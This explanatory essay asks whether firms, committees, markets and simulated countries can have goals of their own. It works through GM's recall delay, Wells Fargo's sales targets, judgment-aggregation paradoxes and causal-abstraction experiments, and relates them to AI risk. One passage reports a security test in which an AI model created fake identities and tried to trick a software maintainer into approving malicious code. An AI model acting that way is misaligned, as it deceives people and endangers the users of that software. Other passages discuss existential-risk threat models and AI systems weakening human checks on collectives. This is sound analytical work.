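# Can firms, markets and other collectives have goals of their own, and what follows for AI risk?

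## What it means for a group to have a goal of its own

Group agency is the idea that an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, can have goals and beliefs of its own, beyond those of its members, and act on them. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described the state as an "artificial man" that people make out of themselves. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), by contrast, described a merchant who seeks only his own gain and is led by an "invisible hand" to promote an end he never intended. Philosophers and economists still disagree about which description fits a given company or market, and researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have joined the debate.

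The carmaker General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it linked to at least 13 deaths, as the news agency AP reported when GM forced out 15 employees over the affair. No one has shown that any GM employee wanted this delay. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, led the company's internal inquiry. His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), describes a key that turned too easily to the "Accessory" position, so that the car stalled while moving and lost its power steering and power brakes. GM's engineers knew about the stalls. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to Accessory also disabled the airbags, so they did not treat the stalls as a safety matter, and committees debated whether a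 repair was worth its cost. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, witnesses described a "GM salute", arms crossed and pointing outward at other people, which meant that someone else was responsible.

One engineer's conduct explains part of the delay. He had approved the substandard switch, later authorised a better one without changing the part number, and then told GM's own investigators that he had never changed the switch. But Valukas put most of the blame on ignorance and bureaucracy, and he found no deliberate cover-up. Did GM itself have the goal of avoiding the recall, even though none of its people did, or did the delay arise without any such goal, as a traffic jam does?

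### What counts as an agent

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something with representational states, which encode how things are, motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Group Agency* explains that such an agent intervenes whenever its surroundings fail to match what its motivations specify. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls List's version the most systematic recent account of collectives as agents. A supermarket chain can meet this definition without having a mind separate from those of its staff. Its stock records represent what is on the shelves, its sales plan sets what ought to be there, and its buyers order more when stock falls short of the plan.

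In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that talk of a group's goals can be more than a figure of speech. Economists explain the behaviour of firms by ascribing goals to them, and many scholars of international relations do the same for states. List holds that if nobody can explain a collective's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe the goals are real, just as the place of gravity in physics gives us a provisional reason to believe in gravity. The argument applies only to organised collectives. Nobody explains anything by ascribing a purpose to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, and List treats even workers on strike, who share an aim and act together, as a set of individual agents. A group agent in this sense is a collective that has its own goals and beliefs and acts on them coherently enough for an observer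 to predict it as one agent. Its members (the people, firms or AI systems whose actions make up its behaviour) may still disagree about its direction.

The appeal to prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will do what it was built to do, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously"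 is a true believer in the full sense.

The intentional stance works on people and chess computers, and to some extent on thermostats. Dennett even tells of an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning "wants" the best way to ground. A single successful prediction is therefore weak evidence of agency. List accordingly treats success with the stance as good evidence of agency, while Dennett holds that agency consists in such success. In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) use a weaker standard than either. They call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and they accept that the same robot may be an agent at work and a piece of metal on the scrapheap.

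Other philosophers reject the whole approach. Fourie recounts how Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate intention. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that only conscious minds literally contain intentions, while a company has them merely "as if". This objection has force in deciding whom to blame or punish, but much less in predicting what a company will do, since a firm that behaves as if it sought growth will take the same steps whether or not it literally intends to grow.

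Pettit later argued in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* that, in practice, only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, and that the group agents people recognise can all make contracts and commitments. Pettit (2023) counts states among them. GM passes this test because it signs contracts, whereas nobody can sign anything on behalf of the petrol market. Yet GM's status as an agent does not settle whether the delay was among its goals, because agents do many things they never aimed to do.

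### Three meanings of a collective goal

The cybernetician Stafford Beer coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Taken literally, it makes every regular effect of a system one of its goals. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that the New York bus system carries passengers, emits carbon dioxide and crushes ants, but only carrying passengers is its purpose. Saying so is informative because it excludes the other effects.

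Someone who claims that a collective has a goal beyond its members' intentions could mean any of these:

- An *unintended outcome* is a result of many actions that no member aimed at and that nothing steers towards. GM's late recall looks like one.
- A *selected-for goal* is a result that a system keeps producing because the members or practices that produce it survive and spread. If the lenders who ask the fewest questions win the most customers, and the careful ones copy them or close, lending grows careless even if every banker regrets it. Competition of this sort, which removes whoever does worse by some measure whatever anyone intends, is *selection pressure*.
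- A *represented goal* is one that the collective has stated or encoded somewhere, in a charter, a target or a plan, and that guides its decisions. A bank's annual sales target is an example.

Real firms combine represented goals, selection and unintended outcomes. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the American bank's independent directors, examined how branch staff came to sell customers products they did not need and sometimes to open accounts without authorisation. The retail division had a represented goal of large yearly growth in the number of products sold. It also had something close to selection, because staff saw that high sellers won praise and rewards, and many feared losing their jobs if they missed the target. For the division's leaders, the unauthorised accounts were mostly an unintended outcome. The directors thought these leaders had hidden the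 scale of the problem so that they could deal with it on their own terms, and probably not to encourage it. Some managers explicitly pushed subordinates to sell unnecessary products, so part of the harm can be explained without a theory of groups.

People who confuse the three meanings can agree on every fact about the bank and still argue over whether it "wanted" false accounts, and they will also choose the wrong remedy. An unintended outcome may stop once someone with authority understands what is happening. A represented goal needs rewriting. Rewriting a charter does little against a selected-for goal, because competition still rewards the old behaviour. Wells Fargo's managers blamed individual wrongdoers and dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations, but the directors concluded that the only definitive solution was to stop using sales goals to pressure staff.

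### Four tests

Four tests help to tell these possibilities apart in a particular case.

The *prediction* test is whether treating a group as one agent predicts its behaviour better than modelling its members does. Without the comparison with members, the test would be too easy to pass, as it was with the electrician's lightning. GM does badly on it. A single agent trying to save money had good reason to act by 2011, when outside lawyers warned the company that it might face punitive damages, but the investigation languished. A model of engineers who lacked one crucial fact, and of committees that each left the matter to another, fits the record better. Wells Fargo's retail division does better on the test than GM. An observer who treated it as an agent seeking ever more sales would have expected poorer accounts as the targets grew harder to meet, and the share of new accounts into which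 customers paid more than a trivial sum did fall, from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. But a model of clerks afraid for their jobs gives the same forecast. Treating the division as one agent gives a shorter description, but not an obviously more accurate one.

*Divergence.* Whether a group's goal differs from what its members intend can depend on which members one asks. The bank's senior leaders wanted sales growth, while regional leaders beneath them protested that the targets produced accounts nobody used. A goal that no member at any rank holds would be a much stronger case. This is possible at least in theory, since a committee that votes point by point can adopt a decision that every member rejects.

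*Mechanism.* If a group has a goal of its own, something should keep the group pursuing it from one decision to the next. That may be a decision rule, a scheme of incentives, or selection among competing firms. It can also be a division of work that leaves no member with the whole picture, as at GM. Among AI systems, it may also be shared training, since copies of one model may favor the same choices without communicating. If nobody can identify a mechanism, the "goal" is probably just a name for the result.

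*Persistence* means that the goal survives new members and attempts at correction. At Wells Fargo, allegations of sales misconduct rose from 2007 to the end of 2013 despite high staff turnover and steady dismissals. They fell after the bank slowed the growth of its targets and its control departments paid more attention. Both changes came at about the same time, so the figures cannot show which one caused the fall. The figures also don't quite fit the directors' conclusion, because the share of funded accounts had passed 95% by 2016, but the bank did not announce the end of its sales goals until September of that year. Duration alone is weak evidence of a goal, since GM's delay lasted ten years with nothing steering the company towards it. The test is whether the behaviour returns after someone has seriously tried to stop it.

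### What AI adds

In AI safety research, *alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what the people it should serve want, and *misalignment* is the lack of it. Korinek and Balwit separate direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned, because it does what its operator wants, but it is not socially aligned. The same terms can describe a company that serves its owners at the expense of others. Some writers go further and say that companies are already misaligned superintelligences.

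An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal over many steps. Fourie cites a cyber-security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, researched the human maintainers of a software project, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. A *multi-agent system* consists of several AI agents that interact, for example by working together or competing. Such a system is a collective, so we can ask the same questions about it that we ask about a firm.

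The gravest worry is *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. To argue that collectives of people and machines could cause such a catastrophe, a writer needs a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how it would happen and what could stop it. "The economy might turn against us" is too vague to be a threat model because it doesn't specify who does what, which of the three kinds of goal is at work, or why nobody corrects the problem in time.

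Such accounts give AI a special place because, as List observes, a group agent can act only if some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. Until now every company and every state has had to work through people, who can refuse. AI could take over their jobs and so remove that check. Korinek and Balwit add that delegation to AI becomes more dangerous as it grows more frequent, involves higher stakes and leaves people less able to oversee the work. They also note that a delegate needs some freedom of action to be useful, and that the same freedom lets it do damage when its goals are wrong.

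Human members only weakly restrain a group's pursuit of its goal. At Wells Fargo, the regional leaders who objected did not prevail for years, and at GM it took an outside expert, hired by a plaintiff's lawyer, to take the switches apart and find the change. If AI systems did both the selling and the supervising, even that much resistance would depend on how their developers had trained them and whether outsiders could still investigate.

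## A committee that adopts a decision every member rejects

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example of Pettit's to show how a group can arrive at a view that none of its members holds. Three employees of a worker-owned company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims.

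| | Serious danger? | Guard works? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (3–0) |

None of the three employees has reasoned badly. One who thinks the guard useless, for example, has good reason to keep her money. If they vote only on the last question, they unanimously keep the pay rise. If they vote on the three reasons and let the answers decide, they give it up. The results differ because each reason has a two-to-one majority, but no employee belongs to all three majorities.

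The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already described the pattern in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if a valid contract existed and his conduct breached it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, a second finds a breach but no valid contract, and a third finds both. The defendant loses if the court counts votes on each issue separately, but wins if it counts votes on liability itself. Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. A group that follows the majority on each of several connected questions may contradict itself, so it must sometimes overrule a majority to stay consistent.

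### Why a better voting rule does not help

One might suspect that simple majority voting is to blame and look for a better aggregation procedure, meaning a rule that turns members' votes or judgments into one collective decision. List and Pettit proved that the search must fail if the procedure has to meet these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it works for any combination of views that the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
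- *Anonymity*: it treats members equally, so the result stays the same if two of them swap opinions.
- *Systematicity*: it treats propositions alike. The group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the same pattern of support brings the same verdict whatever the claim is about.
- *Rational output*: the group accepts either each claim or its denial (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts whatever follows logically from its other judgments (deductive closure).

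The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who must judge two independent claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial, "not both P and Q". An example with three members is enough to show why it holds.

| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Votes in favour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

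P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each. A procedure that treats members equally and propositions alike can depend only on the number of supporters, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, its views are inconsistent, because P and Q together contradict "not both". If it rejects them, then rejecting "not both" means it must accept "P and Q" to have a complete set of views, but "P and Q" implies P, which it has also rejected.

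The argument does not depend on how many votes a claim needs, so a two-thirds rule fails just as a simple majority does. The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, the problem arises if half the members accept "P and Q" and half deny it, since equal treatment then forces the group to accept both "P and Q" and its denial, or neither.

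Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, because a group may have no good reason to handle a conclusion in the same way as the reasons for it. List and Pettit themselves call it demanding, and later theorists replaced their conditions with others. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) starts from an established result about which sets of propositions a group can judge rationally under requirements inspired by Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, including that no member dictates the outcome.

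### What a group has to give up

Courts and companies reach consistent decisions, so they must break at least one of the conditions. They can relax universal domain by talking until their views converge. Their views have converged enough if the members can stand in a single line where, on every question, those who say yes are on one side and those who say no are on the other. In an odd-numbered group, the person in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the group's decisions are consistent if hers are. The three employees cannot form such a line, because each is alone in denying one of the reasons, so all three would have to stand at one of its two ends.

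Giving up anonymity means letting someone decide, so members no longer have an equal say. Company directors often have this role, perhaps only when the members' views conflict, and shareholders can revolt against them. Letting a director decide also weakens the case for a group mind, because the group's views may simply be the director's.

A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it must judge *k* questions and accepts a claim only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it, its judgments never contradict one another. The employees face four questions, so a claim needs the support of more than three quarters of them, which in a group of three means everyone. They would keep their pay rise and take no official position on the danger, the guard or the loss. List and Pettit warn that a group needing this much agreement would usually be unable to get anything done. They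 object even more strongly to giving up consistency or deductive closure, because judgments that conflict, or whose consequences the group ignores, can hardly guide action.

That leaves systematicity, which *premise-based voting* gives up. Members vote on the reasons, and the group accepts whatever follows from the results. The group can then explain its decisions, which matters to a promotions committee or a public body that has to justify them. But the procedure ignores members' views on the conclusion, and somebody must first decide which claims count as reasons. The employees could just as well reason backwards. Since they all think the sacrifice is a mistake, at least one of the three reasons must be wrong, though they can't tell from the votes which one it is.

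The employees could drop the procedure once they see where it leads, since they own the company and no theorem prevents them from voting again. Pettit can accept this, because he includes the acquiescence of individual members among the elements of group agency. But it limits what the example establishes. A decision that everyone dislikes and anyone can reopen is unlikely to last long. It will last longer if something outside the group binds the members to their reasons, as legal doctrine binds a court or a founder's instructions bind a trust.

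Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about the moment when members adopt a procedure. Pettit holds that individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but that undertaking looks like something only an existing agent could do. List adds to his point about strikers that joint action can help to create a group agent, which suggests an answer. Three individuals can agree on a voting rule much as they would agree to share a taxi, without already being a group agent.

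### From a voting rule to a group agent

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit conclude from results like these that a group must develop "a mind of its own" to be rational. The group's attitudes still depend entirely on what its members contribute, but they depend on the members' attitudes taken as a whole rather than claim by claim.

Suppose a second trio of employees all think the danger is trivial. They too unanimously oppose the sacrifice, and under premise-based voting their group rejects it. The first group makes the sacrifice even though its members hold the same opinion of it, so knowing only what the members think about the sacrifice is not enough to predict what their group will do. Someone who wants to change the first group's decision has to change a vote on one of the reasons, or change the voting rule, because the members already think the sacrifice is a bad idea.

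However, anyone who knows the rule and the votes on the reasons can predict the group's decision perfectly without mentioning a group mind. On the prediction test, treating the employees as one agent therefore has no advantage over modelling the members and their procedure. Treating a group as one agent is more useful when the votes are hidden. List and Pettit describe a party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and that must consider in September whether to spend less on other things. If the party also refuses to borrow and keeps to both decisions, an observer who has read the two announcements can forecast the cuts without knowing about its factions. But the party may abandon the defence increase instead, and to predict that, the observer would need to know about the factions.

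Several philosophers think that even this much talk of group agents is only a manner of speaking. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) accepts that majorities can contradict themselves, and that a group's judgments may therefore differ from those of its members. But he denies that the group controls the outcome, because whoever decides to hold votes on the three reasons instead of on the sacrifice itself has in effect chosen the result. Ordinary voters also have some power to change the result by voting insincerely. Employee 1, for example, thinks the danger is serious but the guard is useless. If she mainly wants to keep her pay rise, she can vote that the danger is slight. Employee 2 already votes that way, so the committee rejects that reason by two to one, and therefore rejects the sacrifice. Moen cites theorems by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showing that, with three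 or more possible outcomes, any procedure short of dictatorship can be manipulated through the agenda or through insincere votes.

Moen infers from this that the members' preferences explain the outcome whichever way it goes. If the employees vote honestly and the sacrifice goes through, they must have cared more about the reasons than about the result, and if they lie to block it, they must have cared more about the result. His argument is less convincing as an account of control, because it infers the preferences from the votes and would fit either outcome. It also assumes that the employees can foresee how their votes will combine, but someone who doesn't know how her colleagues will vote may be surprised by what her honest answers produce. Moen shows that the outcome can be explained in terms of individuals, but not that the individuals always meant it to happen.

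Moen's other argument in *Redundant Group Agency* is stronger. A group needs true beliefs to pursue its goals, and List and Pettit compare its members to eyes and ears. But Moen points out that members may have reasons to misreport what they know. In one of his cases, all three members believe a claim, but two vote against it because accepting it might lead to a conclusion they oppose. The group then officially rejects something that everyone in it believes. An observer who treated the group as a rational agent would expect it to accept the claim, and could explain the rejection only by looking at the members. Something similar happened at Wells Fargo if, as its independent directors thought, the retail division's leaders hid the scale of the sales problem. List and Pettit discuss strategic voting, but they do not think it undermines the reality of group agents.

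Pettit answers the fictionalists in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), where he distinguishes three views. The first is that group agency is a metaphor. Another, which he finds in Hobbes, is that it belongs to the person or people who speak for the group. Hobbes thought that the voice of the majority could count as the voice of all, and the discursive dilemma is a good reply to him because majority votes can contradict one another. The remaining view is that we can explain society without group agents. Against this view, Pettit relies on Dennett's test, which holds that if we succeed in interpreting a system as an agent, its agency is not fictional. Moen replies that success is not enough when a more accurate explanation in terms of the members is available.

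Ludwig (2017), in *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, thinks the objection can also deal with companies that outlive everyone who works for them. He appeals to roles that exist because people collectively accept them, much as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. A treasurer who signs a cheque exercises her own agency in such a role, and her successor will do the same. A company can therefore keep to a policy for decades through individuals who intend to do their jobs, without a further mind that has the policy. Little in this account conflicts with List and Pettit's account of how groups work, because they too hold that a group acts only through its members. They and Ludwig disagree over whether to call the lasting pattern of behaviour an agent, and a forecaster can leave that question open.

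The most recent critique, Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), goes further, arguing that List and Pettit have shown only that it is convenient to talk of group agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human cooperation through individuals who form a common aim and take on roles in pursuing it, as hunters do when they go after an antelope together. Spiegel observes that the laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than a description of every particle, yet they reduce to statistical mechanics. This comparison gives her case little support, because physicists can explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules without concluding that temperature is a fiction.

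Spiegel makes a stronger point when she asks why inconsistent majorities should be evidence of a group mind. One could say instead that the attempt to form a group view has failed, or that the members have gone along with some output, knowingly or not. This seems right for three employees with no agreed procedure. A court, however, has to give a ruling, and its decision rule may produce one that most of its judges oppose. Spiegel can still say that the judges assent to the rule. List and Pettit would reply that we can miss a pattern of behaviour if we look only at individuals. Moen rejects their comparison of a group to a brain, because neurons do not vote strategically to get the outcome they prefer.

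### Groups with no settled preference

When the employees vote on what they want, they can also end up with no definite preference as a group, even though each of them has one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785. Suppose the company can afford only one of three things: the pay rise, the guard or a new canteen. The employees rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
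|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | pay rise | guard | canteen |
| Employee 2 | guard | canteen | pay rise |
| Employee 3 | canteen | pay rise | guard |

Employees 1 and 3 prefer the pay rise to the guard, and employees 1 and 2 prefer the guard to the canteen. A group with consistent preferences would then prefer the pay rise to the canteen, but employees 2 and 3 prefer the canteen to the pay rise. Social scientists call this circle of majority preferences a *Condorcet cycle*.

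If the employees compare two options and then put the winner up against the third, the option held back until last always wins. If they start with the pay rise and the guard, the pay rise wins but then loses to the canteen. If they start with the guard and the canteen, the guard wins but then loses to the pay rise. An observer who inferred what the group wanted from its choices would get a different answer for each order of voting. The group would also pay a small fee to swap the canteen for the guard, another to swap the guard for the pay rise, and a third to swap the pay rise for the canteen, leaving it with what it had at the start but poorer by three fees.

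In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow, an American economist, proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet three conditions at once: the group ranks one option above another whenever every member does, its ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and no single member dictates the result. List and Pettit compare their own theorem with established results about combining preferences in a companion paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004).

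Groups can have coherent preferences despite Arrow's theorem. The employees will have a coherent group ranking if their individual rankings happen to fit together. They can also ensure one by choosing a rule that breaks one of the theorem's conditions, such as a scoring system where the group's ranking of two options may depend on a third. How far a group behaves like a single agent may therefore vary with its voting rule. But even if every member has stable desires, the group may not have a stable goal.

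The workplace example shows that a group following an ordinary rule can consistently hold a judgment that no member holds, and act on it. This is narrower than a claim about goals, because the employees already shared the aim of making their work safer at a price they could bear, and they agreed on which considerations mattered. They differed over facts, and the group's decision departed from their wishes about the means. List and Pettit's theorem applies equally to claims about what a group ought to do, so the same process could in principle lead a group to adopt an aim that no member holds. But the example gives very little reason to think the group would keep pursuing that aim. If employee 3 reads an inspection report and decides that the danger is slight after all, the majority on that question flips, and the group drops its plan to buy the guard.

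## Five simulated countries: a test of when a group behaves as one agent

Suppose the supplier halves the price of the guard while the three employees are still deciding whether to buy it. The lower price might win over employee 3, who could not bear the original loss of pay, but it would not change the committee's decision. If the committee votes on the reasons, it was already going to buy the guard, and if it votes on the sacrifice itself, employees 1 and 2 still outvote employee 3. An observer who thought of the committee as a single buyer would have expected the price cut to make the sale more likely.

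Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define collective agency through experiments of this kind. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts how the group's behaviour changes when its situation changes. This gives the intentional stance a mathematical form that works for groups. Their main worry is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent, with goals and abilities that none of them has alone.

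### What an agent would do if the world changed

A *causal model* lists variables and a rule for how each depends on the others. For example, rain makes streets wet, and wet streets cause accidents. An *intervention* changes a variable or a rule from outside, and the model can be used to work out the effects. Hosing down the street causes accidents but not rain. An *abstraction* is a simpler model of the same system, together with a translation between the two. A single demand curve is a valid abstraction of a bakery's thousand customers if, whatever price the bakery sets, their purchases add up to the number on the curve.

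The account also needs a definition of a single agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would change the price if its customers became more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

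Their main example is a mouse on ice between two squares, one of which usually holds cheese. The mouse heads for the cheese and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the experimenters move the cheese and let the mouse learn from repeated trials, it changes direction. If they make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it does best to aim away from the cheese. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means to something else. Experiments like these can therefore show whether something is an agent and what its goal is.

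A thermostat is harder to classify. It reacts to cold, but if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its design process. They treat most AI systems trained by reward the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed world and the finished system generally does not.

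### A learner made of two parts

Many AI systems that learn from rewards have an *actor-critic* design. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. For example, suppose a delivery robot earns a tip on 90% of the trips when it arrives on time and 10% of the trips when it is late. It arrives on time on 70% of trips by the main road and 20% by the back road. A well-trained critic predicts a tip with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the main road and 0.26 for the back road, so the actor takes the main road. If roadworks mean that only 10% of trips by the main road are on time, the critic learns to predict 0.18 for that road, and the actor switches to the back road.

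The critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward, and the actor maximises the critic's prediction, so neither part's objective is to earn tips. Kenton and colleagues discuss a puzzle that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised about such systems. One apparently reasonable diagram of the learner implies that it has no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although it clearly does influence both to get more reward. They suggested that a coarser diagram with a single agent was also accurate, but did not show why.

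Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a version with one decision, two actions and two states of the world, the actor picks an action that a single agent maximising reward could have picked, whatever the probabilities. The single-agent model is thus a valid abstraction, and the learner has a goal that neither part has. This clearly passes the divergence test, but it gives little cause for alarm, because engineers put the two parts together for this purpose. The proof covers only changes to the actions, the roads and the tips. If someone froze the critic's predictions before the roadworks began, the actor would keep taking the main road, and the single-agent model could not represent this fault because it has no critic.

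Two agents can share a goal without forming a single agent. Suppose two colleagues must each choose between an old program and a new one. Both gain 1 if they both use the old program, 2 if they both use the new one, and nothing if they choose differently, because their files are then incompatible. A single agent choosing for both would pick the new program. Two people who each respond as well as they can to the other may stay with the old one, because neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a pair choosing this way does not form a collective agent, but that it does if each chooses on the correct assumption that the other will follow. They note that this may matter for AI agents, which might interact with copies of themselves or inspect one another's internal workings.

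### Pollution by vote

To measure collective agency by degrees, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total and between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility, meaning how well an outcome suits her, is

*U* = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is her own country's pollution and *Q* is the world total. The first term is her benefit from polluting industry, the second makes additional pollution at home less attractive, and the third is the harm from pollution everywhere. Citizens differ in their values of *a*, *b* and *d*. The intervention lowers each citizen's *a* by some amount, as a tax or a campaign might.

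The detailed model treats all 1,000 citizens as players and looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice. The simple model has just five players, the countries, and assumes that each has a utility of the same form:

*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

A country with this utility does best by choosing *q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*. The ratio *D*/*B* determines how far it cuts back as world pollution rises, and *A*/*B* measures how much it wants to pollute.

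For two of the voting rules, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated *D*/*B* from simulations that changed only the preferences of people in other countries. They assumed that interventions don't change this ratio. Then they trained a neural network to convert the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences into a new *A*/*B* for each country, and tested the forecasts on 500 interventions that the network had not seen. The baseline forecast is that pollution stays at the level it has without intervention (the average level, for the rule that involves chance).

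| Voting rule | Error of country model | Error of baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximises the sum of their utilities. Payments between them make it in each citizen's interest to report truthfully. The sum has the same form as each citizen's utility, with *A* as the total of all the *a*s and likewise for the other parameters, so the country model is exact by construction. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic and use it as a simple check. The 95.0% result shows that their procedure works where the right answer is already known, and the remaining error comes from the network.

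Under *median voting*, the country adopts the level at which as many citizens want more as want less. The country model removed 88.6% of the error. This result is more informative because a tax or campaign can change which citizen is in the middle, so the country need not behave like one agent with a stable utility.

A *random dictator* rule picks one citizen in each country by lot and follows her preferences. The same tax can then lead to quite different levels of pollution, depending on who is picked, and the network is given only the tax. Chance affected the outcome so much that even the baseline's error was nearly four times as large as under the other rules. When Jørgensen and colleagues gave the model the average of the citizens' *d*/*b* ratios instead of an estimate, it still did worse than a forecast of no change.

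In any one draw, though, each country does exactly what its dictator, a single rational agent, would do. Someone who knew who the five dictators were could forecast pollution perfectly by modeling only them. The country model fails because the next draw brings new dictators with different preferences, so no country has a lasting goal.

### How much the translation explains

The good result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the country's choice gives *A*/*B* = 2(*q* + (*D*/*B*)*Q*), so for any pollution levels, some set of appetites makes them the countries' best choices. A sufficiently flexible network given every citizen's change could therefore match any deterministic voting rule, even one that raises pollution whenever citizens want less of it. In the model, that country would count as a rational agent whose appetite for pollution grows as its citizens' appetite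 shrinks.

The same difficulty arises when researchers use abstractions to find out which algorithm a neural network has learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limits on the translation, any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In experiments, near-perfect matches appeared even in untrained networks with random settings. The translations also worked on new data, so testing on the 500 unseen interventions does not rule out the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats which translations to allow as an open question. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that some limits may be necessary but think the limits should depend on the application.

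One natural test would restrict the model so that a country's appetite depends only on its own citizens. Another would compare the country model with a network that forecasts pollution directly, without treating anyone as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues report neither test, and a baseline that predicts no change is easy to beat.

The prediction test compares a country model with a model of the country's members. Here the model of the members is the simulation itself, so no country model could be more accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues hope instead that country models will need less computation, will work where nobody can simulate the members, and will let researchers answer questions such as how one country would react to another's policy. The first two advantages are limited in this example, because the network requires data on how the intervention changes each citizen's preferences,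 and it was trained on 1,000 outcomes of the detailed model.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

A more basic objection is that anything can count as pursuing some goal. Whatever a system does, it maximises a utility function that assigns the same value to every outcome. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees and could be described as having that goal. Similarly, a rock could be described as having the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

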